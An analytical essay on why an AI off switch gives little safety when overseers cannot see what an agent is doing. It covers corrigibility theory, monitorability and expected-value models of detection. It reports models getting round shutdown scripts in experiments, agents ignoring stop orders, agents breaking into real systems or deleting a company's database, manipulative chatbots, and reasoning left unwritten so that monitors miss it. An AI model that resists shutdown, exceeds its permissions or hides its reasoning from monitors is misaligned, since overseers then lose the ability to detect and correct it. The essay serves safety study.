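# Opacity of AI systems as a limit on the safety value of an off switch

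## What it means to be able to stop an AI system and not understand it

An off switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means by which the people responsible for the system can stop it, such as a button, a typed instruction, a command that ends the program, or cutting the power. The case for having one is much the same as for the emergency stops on lifts, saws and trains. But a saw's operator can easily see when it starts to cut the wrong thing. An AI system may work for hours on a task that nobody follows step by step, and its overseer (the person or organisation entitled to stop it) may see no sign of trouble. Opacity is the overseer's inability to learn, from what they can observe, what the system is doing, why, or what it will do next. It limits the safety value of an off switch because an overseer who cannot tell that a system is doing harm has no reason to stop it.

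### Agents, weights and written reasoning

The systems at issue are mostly language model agents. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop with tools: the model writes a command, the software around it carries the command out, the result comes back as further text, and the model writes the next command. Such agents browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government.)

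The model's response to a text depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it calculates output from input. An automated procedure, rather than an engineer, sets each number. It gives the model a task, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly towards values that would have scored better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the process as trial and error on a huge scale, and adds that even the engineers who oversee it have little idea what happens inside the finished system.

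So the weights do not show what a model aims at. The file contains no line that states a goal, only numbers whose joint effect appears when the model runs. Knowing how the training went does not settle the matter either. Scores reward results, and two models with different aims earn the same score for as long as both aims lead to the same results. A model that tries to do a job well and a model that tries to get a good mark for the job may look identical until a task comes along on which the marking is faulty. (Words like "aim", "want" and "know" are shorthand in this literature. Thornley invites anyone who objects to them to read "acts as if it wants" instead.)

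Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and something like an aim may appear there in plain words. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) explains that models, like people, need to work through complex problems in steps, and that someone who reads the steps can intervene when one expresses a worrying intention. The reasoning may contain things that training penalises in answers, such as an intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) attributes this to the way developers train reasoning models, which scores the final answer and does not directly supervise the reasoning. However, the written reasoning does not record everything the model computes. Much of the computation happens between one word and the next, and the part an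 overseer would care about is not guaranteed to appear in the text.

### Agents that shut down when people want them to

Thornley calls an artificial agent "shutdownable" if it "shuts down when we want it to shut down". His example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whatever goals it may have, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

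MuZero is also opaque, because nobody can tell from the numbers in its neural network why it prefers one move to another. This hardly matters, since it can only make moves in a game, and an overseer who misjudges it loses only that game.

Thornley then imagines an agent he calls Robot, which knows about its off switch, wants to achieve something, and has the power to interfere. It might disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to other servers or block access to its power source. It might do so even if it did not especially value its own existence, because most goals are easier to reach for an agent that is still running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a coffee-fetching machine, which cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this potential to resist shutdown as the feature that sets AI apart from ordinary engineered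 systems such as lifts, since a lift has no model of its emergency brake and cannot act to defeat it.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down is the obvious way to make it accept an off switch, but *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that the wrong reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent earns a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button, and that reward is lower than what it expects to earn by carrying on, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is higher, it gains by provoking them to press it, perhaps through deliberate harm. In the paper's simplest model, a reward that exactly matches the value of carrying on removes both incentives. Later proposals for shutdown-neutral agents are designed to achieve a similar balance by other means.

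Researchers dispute how far this worry applies to real systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and that staying switched on can serve one goal while frustrating the others. We therefore can't infer what the agent will do without knowing what its goals are and how much each matters. This objection seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on knowledge of the agent's goals, which the model's weights don't give us.

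Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but clearer instructions have reduced or eliminated the resistance. Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for one of them and 2% for another, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to shut themselves down.

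In October 2026, a team that includes Thornley published a larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The team inserted stop requests into records of agents at work and collected 63,000 responses from seven recent models. The models could check each request's signature to tell a real order from a forgery. They failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two standard sets of software tasks, and in 1.4% of cases in recorded sessions of real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, had the highest rate of any model when averaged over all the stop requests in a set, at 11.7% on one of the two sets of software tasks.

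Models that carried on mostly gave mundane reasons, such as that the request looked suspicious, the task came first, or the work was nearly finished. On one task set, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses included no reason, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason is not proof of the real one. They also found that a model that stops readily is not necessarily obeying its overseer. In runs without the signature check, they planted fake stop orders in files the agents had to read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32. On this evidence, today's agents usually stop when the right person tells them to, though the tests involved ordinary programming work, not emergencies.

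### Shutdown as one part of corrigibility

Stopping on request was never the whole of what researchers hoped for. Soares and colleagues use the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction in general, and they set out four requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
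3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Obeying a stop order satisfies part of the first requirement for corrigibility and none of the others. For example, an agent that keeps a firm's accounts could be shutdownable, halting as soon as the owner tells it to, without being corrigible. While it runs, it might report totals that conceal its own errors, ignore an alarm that it notices has stopped working, and pass some of its work to a second agent that takes no orders from anyone.

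Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction" and chose to study it because it is a small, formal model of the larger problem. Thornley notes that his own term requires less than theirs, and Thorstad likewise sets deception and repair aside. The larger problem remained unsolved when Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed the proposed algorithms in *Human Control* and found that none met all four requirements. Carey and Everitt also require the human overseer to be vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.

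The requirement of honesty is the one most closely related to opacity, because a deceptive agent makes itself opaque. But an agent that never deceives anyone can also be opaque if its overseer does not know what to ask or does not look at the answers.

### Four kinds of opacity

Researchers often discuss this problem in terms of monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places an overseer can look: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its written reasoning, its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send each other. An overseer may find nothing in these places for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on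 the reason.

The internals of an AI system may be unreadable. Its developers can record every activation and still not know what most of them represent, much as a brain scan of a chess player shows which regions are active but not which move she is planning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, uses the phrase "black box" for this condition. It presents written reasoning as a way past the problem, though a fragile one that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate.

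A model may reason without writing out its steps, which leaves people only the answer to check. Models are getting better at this. AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology) reported the result in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. An agent that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also do a good deal of unwritten planning, whether or not it intends to hide it. Some developers may also move to designs that do all their reasoning in internal states, which would leave no written reasoning to check.

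The agent may know something that the overseer does not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious case from tests of its Claude models on hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and believed this itself, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic could have ended the runs at any moment, but it did not know that it had a reason to.

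A developer may have records showing that a system should be stopped but not read them in time. Opus 4.7's written reasoning plainly showed that it had recognized its target was real. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but the company did not begin to review its transcripts until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 runs. The records could be understood, but no staff could have read that many transcripts by hand as they came in, and unread records could not prompt anyone to stop the tests during the months when doing so would have helped.

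More reading by people or other models would have solved that last problem, but it would not reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. The kinds of opacity can also combine. According to OpenAI's technical report on the OpenAI incident, agents running on the company's own machines began to reach the public internet against its intentions on 8 July 2026, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Whether the agents would have obeyed a stop order hardly mattered during those eleven days, because the company had not yet detected a reason to give one.

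AISI expects this sort of difficulty to grow. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and several of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. Yet much of the theory of shutdown starts when someone presses the button. Thornley's definition depends on what "we want", which in turn depends on what people believe the agent is doing. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) observes that an AI system that lets people shut it down protects them only if they judge well when to do so and then act on that judgement. He notes that people may have trouble assessing the system and may not want to give up what it does for them. This leaves open how much safety a working switch gives to someone who cannot see what to use it on.

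## The argument that obeying a stop order is not enough

People who hear that an AI system might be dangerous often answer that its owners could just turn it off. A short blog post, *Just switch it off*, replies that the users would first have to realise that the model is dangerous. Set out in full, the reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An off switch prevents harm only if somebody uses it.
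2. An overseer can use it well only if they have grounds for thinking that the agent should stop.
3. An opaque agent gives its overseer few such grounds.
4. Therefore an opaque agent's obedience to stop orders gives, by itself, little safety.

None of this implies that agents are likely to do harm, so someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about that can accept all four lines. His own version of the shutdown problem has the same gap. He asks for an agent that shuts down "when requested to do so" in circumstances where its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and an agent can meet that condition even if nobody makes the request.

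The first premise is close to a truism, but unused switches do seem to be common. *The Law of Stop* used two language models from different laboratories to sort 1,213 incidents of AI harm by what, if anything, stopped the system. Nothing stopped it in 972 of them, and in 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. The database records things that went wrong, so it probably undercounts stops that quietly worked. Agents account for only about a tenth of the incidents. The figures also don't separate people who failed to notice the harm from people who noticed and did nothing.

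For the second premise, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs: an action that would avert the risk, the self-control to perform it, the wish to do so, and the knowledge that the risk is imminent and which action would help. An agent that always obeys supplies only the first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats a correct understanding of the situation, informed by monitoring, as part of the capacity to intervene, along with authority and skill.

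Automating the switch does not remove this requirement. A chemical plant's safety system shuts the plant down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and it works because engineers know which readings come before an accident. Designers of a similar system for an AI agent would have to know what to measure.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, since opacity is the inability to learn such things. But an agent can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and distinguishes two ways people can fail to see a danger. They may not notice how powerful an agent has become, or they may know how powerful it is but not notice that it is heading toward a harmful outcome. In the second case, they could know everything the agent can do and still see no reason to stop it.

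### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt give definitions that make the argument exact. In their model the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to comply. H = 0 stands for a request to shut down and S = 0 for an actual shutdown, which has to include any further agents that the first one has set up. U is the human's utility, a number for how well things turn out for them, with zero as the neutral level. To simplify their notation a little, let I be everything the human can observe when deciding, and let U₀ be the utility that results if the agent shuts down. Their three conditions are:

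- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty. The "do" extends the condition to requests that the human would never in fact make.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. Whenever letting the agent proceed is worse in expectation than stopping it, given what the human can observe, the human requests shutdown.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent does no harm on average.

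Requiring caution prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown while still obeying every order. Without that requirement, the agent could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it because stopping it would be worse than letting it run. An agent that runs an electricity network might become indispensable without having planned to.

Their running example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. A fair coin decides whether the user values the conversation (l = 1) or would be better off without it (l = 0). The chatbot either manipulates the user (m = 1) or doesn't (m = 0), and the user's request is h = m ⊕ l, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match. An unmanipulated user therefore asks for the right thing, and a manipulated one asks for the opposite. The chatbot then chooses whether to keep running (s = 1) or shut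 down (s = 0), and the user's utility is u = s(2l − 1). That comes to +1 for a conversation the user values, −1 for one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The formulas give these results for three ways the chatbot might behave:

| What the chatbot does | User values the chat | User does not | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, obeys | runs, +1 | stops, 0 | +½ |
| Manipulates, obeys | stops, 0 | runs, −1 | −½ |
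| Manipulates, does the opposite of what the user asks | runs, +1 | stops, 0 | +½ |

The chatbot in the middle row never disobeys, but its user would be better off without it. The user is not vigilant and lets the bad conversations continue.

### Why the three conditions together guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof is short:

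1. Take every state of information the human might be in, and separate the states in which letting the agent proceed is worse in expectation than stopping it from the states in which it isn't.
2. In the states where proceeding is worse, vigilance means that the human requests shutdown, and obedience means that the agent shuts down. The expected utility is then exactly that of stopping, E[U₀ | I].
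3. In the remaining states the human may let the agent run, which is at least as good in expectation as stopping. If they stop it anyway, they get the value of stopping. In both cases the expected utility is at least E[U₀ | I].
4. Averaging over all the states, weighted by their probabilities, gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
5. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Obedience matters in step 2, but only after vigilance has produced a request to stop. Without vigilance, the step fails however obedient the agent is.

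An agent that meets the three conditions benefits people, but an agent can also benefit people without meeting them, as the chatbot in the bottom row of the table does. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that benefit to the human and corrigibility are in general logically independent.

The bottom-row chatbot is still flawed, and a second theorem identifies the flaw. The researcher Alexander Turner had suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't obstruct them and would still serve them if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt turn this into a test that considers various changes in what the human wants, each with a matching change in how the human behaves. The agent is non-obstructive if, under every such change, having it around is at least as good in expectation as having it shut down. The theorem is that an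 agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the human's vigilance intact.

The bottom-row chatbot fails this test. Suppose that its user comes to care about nothing except being obeyed. The chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, which now gives an expected utility of −1, against 0 for shutting it down. (Caution plays no part in the theorem because the comparison is with shutdown and not with zero. An indispensable agent can pass.)

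To prove the "only if" half, Carey and Everitt calculate how much harm a single lapse of vigilance could do. Suppose the human has some probability p, however small, of failing to stop the agent when they should. Then change the human's utility function so that each such failure lowers their utility by α. Expected utility now contains the term −pα, and α can be as large as we like. If p is one in a thousand and α is ten million, the lapses lower expected utility by 10,000, which could outweigh everything good the agent does. A similar proof shows the same for an agent that occasionally disobeys.

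This worst-case result shows that the guarantee gives no lower bound once vigilance is less than perfect, though α is tiny for an agent like MuZero, which can only lose a game. Still, in the mathematics, an overseer who misses one case in a thousand breaks the guarantee as thoroughly as an agent that ignores one order in a thousand. Shutdown researchers have mostly worried about the agent.

### What a vigilant overseer can still miss

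Vigilance depends on what the overseer can observe, but the definition doesn't require the overseer to observe anything. Carey and Everitt note that an overseer who sees nothing can satisfy it by requesting shutdown every time, and that more information about what the agent will do lets the overseer stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Suppose instead that the chatbot in the example doesn't manipulate anyone, but the user can't tell good conversations from bad ones, perhaps because it gives financial advice that takes years to prove right or wrong. Half the conversations are good, and each of those is worth +1. If each bad one is worth −2, letting the chatbot run is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ per conversation on average, so a vigilant user has to stop every conversation and loses all the good ones. If each bad one is worth only −½, the average is ½ × 1 − ½ × ½ = +¼. The user may then let every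 conversation run, and half of them do harm. In both cases, a user who could tell the difference would stop only the bad conversations and gain ½ per conversation on average.

The user who let everything run was vigilant throughout. Nothing visible suggested that any particular conversation was bad, so the definition of vigilance never required the user to stop one. The guarantee of non-negative benefit also held, but it applies only to the average over all cases that look the same to the overseer and does not protect the person in one of the bad cases.

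The definition of vigilance also does not require anyone to seek out information. It counts only the information that the decision depends on, so an unread transcript is excluded. An organisation that stops reading its logs is therefore no less vigilant by this definition, although it may have to stop its agents more often to remain vigilant if it knows how often they go wrong.

That last condition is demanding because Carey and Everitt calculate expected utilities from what the agent would actually do in each situation, not from what the overseer believes it would do. An overseer who believes that one run in a million goes wrong, when the truth is one in a hundred, may fail to be vigilant while doing everything that seems reasonable to them. Opacity hides both individual harms and how common they are. Carey and Everitt suggest remedies such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan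 and interpretability tools that detect lying, but they expect existing methods to fall short of perfect vigilance in some cases.

### Stops that need no detection

The second premise looks too strong, because an overseer can stop an agent on a schedule without any grounds. *dead switches as ai safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a mechanical timer that cuts the power to a cluster of AI chips unless a person resets it, say once a week. Nobody has to detect a threat first. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related idea in 2024, in which chips run only while they hold a valid operating licence.

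For decades, computer engineers have restarted systems without first diagnosing the fault. *Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, reports that rebooting cures a significant fraction of failures in large internet systems, even when the exact cause is unknown. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) describes an earlier scheme by Castro and Liskov that periodically reboots each copy of a service before anyone knows it has failed.

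Such stops limit how long any one run can last, and so how much harm an unsuspected fault can do in a single run. They may also remove faults that build up during a run, such as a misunderstanding that the agent has written into its notes. But a reboot fixes a program by returning it to an earlier, sound state. If the fault is in a model's weights, restarting the agent loads it again. Castro and Liskov's kind of system also relies on only a small portion of the copies being faulty at any time, but a thousand agents running on one model share the same weights, so they could all be faulty at once.

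Whoever decides whether to restart the agent still needs grounds for that decision. A person who resets the weekly timer without learning anything about the agent will reset it every week. Random stops have the same weakness, though they prevent an agent from timing its actions around the schedule. Both kinds of stop are also disruptive, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that restarting from scratch becomes more so as a long-running agent accumulates work and effects on other systems.

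A better version of the idea is to stop by default when in doubt. After the July incident, Axios reports, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent's activity if they cannot identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This fits the vigilance formula, in which a less disruptive stop needs weaker grounds. Candea and colleagues made restarts cause so little disruption that operators could use them at the slightest hint of failure. But both approaches still depend on some sign of trouble, and OpenAI's 30 minutes begin only when an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning raises an alert.

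### Harm as its own alarm

A good objection to the third premise is that people may still notice the damage an agent does, even if nobody can interpret its internal workings. If an agent empties a bank account or deletes a customer database, the owner will probably find out within hours and can order a stop without knowing the agent's goals.

But the signal works only if the victim notices the harm, traces it to the agent, and reaches someone who can stop it. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and blocked it, but it did not know where the intrusion came from and could not switch off the agents responsible. According to *The Law of Stop*, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

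Seeing the harm and being able to reach the switch may not be enough either. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and no one pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. So people can respond effectively to visible harm if they have learned in advance what to do.

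Some harm never becomes visible in this way. An agent that copies confidential files leaves the originals in place, and a weakness inserted into a program may do nothing until someone exploits it. An assistant may also drift from its task through a series of steps that each look sensible, with none warranting a stop on its own. And a capable agent with harmful aims might avoid acts that people would notice, in which case a drop in incidents would not be reassuring.

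### Stopping late

A late stop is often worth a great deal, which is a possible objection to the conclusion that obedience gives "little" safety. Carey and Everitt note that one can pose a separate shutdown problem at each moment of a long run, so an overseer who was ignorant yesterday still gains by acting today. The gain can be large when harm accelerates. If damage doubles every day for ten days, about half the total occurs on the tenth day, and an overseer who missed the first nine can still prevent that half.

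Other harms happen all at once or continue after the agent stops. Two scenarios in *The Law of Stop* illustrate this. In one, an agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. In the other, an agent diverts electricity to its own computers and knocks out the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting that agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. More ordinary agents leave behind messages, orders and payments, and instructions they have already issued may still go through after they stop.

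People can sometimes reverse what an agent has done. *Safe to Resume?* cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action, but 42% reported losing revenue through agent failures. Restricting agents to reversible actions would make late stops more useful. Delay can also make an agent harder to stop. As *Can't we just unplug it?* points out, people come to depend on systems that work well, and those who would lose by a shutdown have a reason to oppose it. An agent that met the caution condition in its first month may no longer meet it in its twelfth.

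### Learning from trial use

A switch can be useful even when nobody presses it, because it lets people try out an agent they would otherwise not dare to run. They can start it on small tasks, watch it, stop it at the first oddity and correct what went wrong. In the process they learn how the agent behaves, which they need to know to be vigilant. This is an exception to the first premise, and it is probably the best argument for having a switch when faults show up early and do limited damage.

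How much the overseers learn from a trial depends on what they can see. If an agent completes 1,000 independent trials without doing any harm, they can be 95% confident that it does harm in fewer than about 3 trials in 1,000. But if they would notice only one harm in ten, 1,000 apparently clean trials allow the same confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100. Both figures hold only if the agent's later work resembles the trials. Unnoticed harm can also increase the danger, because the overseers count the trial as a success and give the agent more to do. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were trials of this kind, and the company learned nothing from the three incidents in them until it read the transcripts.

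## How detection sets the value of a switch

A short calculation can show how much a working switch is worth to an overseer who sees only part of what an agent does. The figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an AI agent a job that would take a person a day. With probability p the agent does harm during the job, at a cost of L. Otherwise it does useful work worth B. Leaving the agent off yields 0. If the company runs the agent and has no way to stop it, the expected value is

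R = (1 − p)B − pL

Now add an off switch and a monitor, which could be a person, a program or another AI model, that raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Four more quantities matter:

- q is the detection rate, the probability that an alarm goes off when the agent is in fact doing harm.
- f is the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm goes off when the agent is doing nothing wrong.
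- s is the probability that the agent stops when the overseer uses the switch.
- d is the share of the harm that has already happened by the time the agent stops.

If the overseer responds to every alarm by using the switch, the outcome changes in two kinds of run:

1. A harmful run sets off an alarm and stops. This has probability pqs. The harm costs dL instead of L, so the stop saves (1 − d)L.
2. A harmless run sets off an alarm and stops. This has probability (1 − p)fs, and the company loses work worth B.

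All other runs turn out as they would have without the switch. The expected gain from stopping on alarms is therefore

G = s[pq(1 − d)L − (1 − p)fB]

A company without a switch can leave the agent off, for 0, or run it, for R. A switch adds the option of running it and stopping on alarms, for R + G. The value of the switch is the difference that this extra option makes to the best the company can do:

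V = max(0, R, R + G) − max(0, R)

V is never negative, because an overseer whose alarms are useless can ignore them.

### When harm is rare

In example A, a day's useful work is worth 1, and a harmful run does damage worth 500. One run in a thousand is harmful. The agent always obeys (s = 1), and 1% of harmless runs set off an alarm. R is then 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, so the agent is worth running even without a switch, though the expected harm cancels about half the value of its work.

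| Detection rate | Harm that happens before the stop | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | all of it | 0 |
| 50% | none | 0.240 |
| 95% | none | 0.465 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.085 |

A perfect monitor would make the switch worth 0.5, the entire expected loss from the harm. With no alarms, the switch is worth nothing, even though the agent would always stop immediately when asked.

Stopping at random doesn't help either. If an alarm is as likely in a harmless run as in a harmful one and comes before any damage, the formula reduces to G = −sqR, which is a loss whenever the agent is worth running. (This has a counterpart on the agent's side, since Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, find that a robot gains nothing by deferring to a human who presses the switch at random.)

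The bottom row of the table shows how much is lost when a stop comes late. In some cases, almost all the harm happens before the stop. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. In example A, once about 98% of the harm happens before the stop, even a monitor with 95% detection isn't worth acting on, because false alarms lose more work than late stops save.

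### When harm is more common

Example B is the same as example A except that harm happens in one run in a hundred. R is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01, so a company without a switch should leave the agent off. If the company has a switch and the alarms come in time, R + G is 5q − 4.02, which is positive only if q is above about 0.80. A monitor that catches half of all harmful runs makes the switch worth 0.24 in example A but nothing in example B, because the agent is still too dangerous to run.

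At 95% detection the switch is worth 0.73. That is all the value the company gets from the agent, because it would not run the agent without the switch. But the value drops to 0.26 if the agent ignores one stop order in ten (s = 0.9). If s is below about 0.85, the company should keep the agent off.

The benefit of a switch therefore depends on obedience multiplied by detection, so if either is zero, the switch has no benefit. Improving the lower one helps more. If the agent in example A obeys 95% of stop orders and the monitor catches 10% of harmful runs, making the agent perfectly obedient adds 0.002 to the value of the switch, while raising detection by the same five percentage points adds 0.024. Real agents with poor monitoring may well be in this position, since the models in the ShutdownMod test complied with nearly all stop requests.

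Decision theorists have studied this combination in general terms for decades. The value of information is the difference between the best a person can expect with it and the best they can expect without it. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* (Merkhofer, 1977) examines how that value depends on how free the person is to act. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) defines flexibility as the ability to gain from information that arrives after the first commitment. Here the first commitment is to start the agent, the alarm is the later information, and the switch is the freedom to act on it.

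### How sure an overseer needs to be

Suppose that an agent is running, no harm has happened yet, and the overseer thinks that it will do harm with probability x. Letting it continue is worth (1 − x)B − xL, and stopping it is worth 0. The two are equal when

x = B/(B + L)

In both examples the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A vigilant overseer would stop the agent at any higher probability. If 80% of the harm has already happened and nobody can undo it, only the remaining 100 units count, and the threshold rises to about 1%.

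Doctors have a rule of the same form for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Their B corresponds to L here, and their H to B. They add that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated one. Organisations that run AI agents may likewise stop them later than the formula recommends.

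With a threshold as low as 0.2%, stopping on every alarm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In a million runs of example A with a detection rate of 95%, a thousand runs are harmful, and 950 of those set off an alarm. The other 999,000 are harmless, but 1% of them, or 9,990, also set off an alarm. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are therefore correct. Someone who investigates each alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and might reasonably suspect that the monitor is faulty. Yet 9% is more than forty times the threshold. Stopping on every alarm loses 9,990 days of work and prevents harm equal to 475,000 days.

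The absence of an alarm is also evidence, and it matters more in example B. The probability of harm there starts at 1%, five times the threshold, so the agent should be off unless monitoring brings that probability below the threshold. With 50% detection, an agent that has set off no alarm still has about a 0.5% chance of doing harm, which is too high. With 95% detection, the chance falls to about 0.05%, and the overseer can let the agent run. The cutoff is again a detection rate of about 80%.

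### False alarms in practice

Published tests of monitors can hide how many alarms would be false in ordinary use, because the tests contain a far higher share of bad runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated how some detectors would perform if attackers hijacked only 2% of sessions. One detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though it would score a random hijacked session above a random one that was not hijacked about 88% of the time.

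The share of correct alarms drops similarly for a detector of failed agent runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). The detector catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs. Nearly all its alarms are correct on the test data, where 87% of runs fail, but only 6% would be correct if 1% of runs failed.

The value of such a monitor depends on the stakes. With those two rates in example A, only about 0.6% of alarms would be real. That is still three times the threshold for stopping the agent, so the overseer should stop it at every alarm, and the switch is worth 0.22. If harm caused a loss of 50 instead of 500, the threshold would be about 2%, and the overseer would do better to ignore the alarms.

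Anyone setting up a monitor also has some choice about how sensitive to make it. Psychologists and engineers study that choice using signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on ambiguous evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the theory's standard formula for expected value, which weights the payoffs of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections by how often each occurs. If the payoffs are −dL for a correct detection, −L for a miss, 0 for a false alarm and B for a correct rejection, the expected value is R + G with a perfectly obedient agent.

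The theory also implies that an overseer can't simply ask for a high q and a low f, because a given monitor can miss fewer harmful runs only by raising more false alarms. The best setting raises an alarm when the evidence is at least (1 − p)B / [p(1 − d)L] times as likely to appear in a harmful run as in a harmless one. In example A with timely alarms, this threshold is about 2.

To see how much the setting matters, suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful runs form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. If the monitor is set to flag only 1% of harmless runs, it catches just 37% of harmful ones, and the switch is worth 0.18. The best setting flags 9% of harmless runs and catches 74% of harmful ones, which makes the switch worth 0.28. A company that wants few false alarms may therefore give up more than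 a third of the safety the switch could provide.

Real monitors can raise far fewer alerts than this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of runs in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. That is less than one alert per 10,000 runs. But we can't tell from the rate alone whether serious trouble is rare or the monitor misses it.

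### Many small chances to notice

A monitor that is poor at spotting harm at any one moment can still be likely to catch a harmful agent if it gets many chances. This is the best reason to think that opacity matters less than the examples suggest. Suppose that a harmful agent takes 50 steps and that each one gives the monitor an independent 5% chance of noticing. The agent gets through all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the monitor has a 92% chance of catching it. Nobody has to understand the agent's goals or read its activations. This estimate may be roughly right for an agent that blunders in varied ways and doesn't try to hide.

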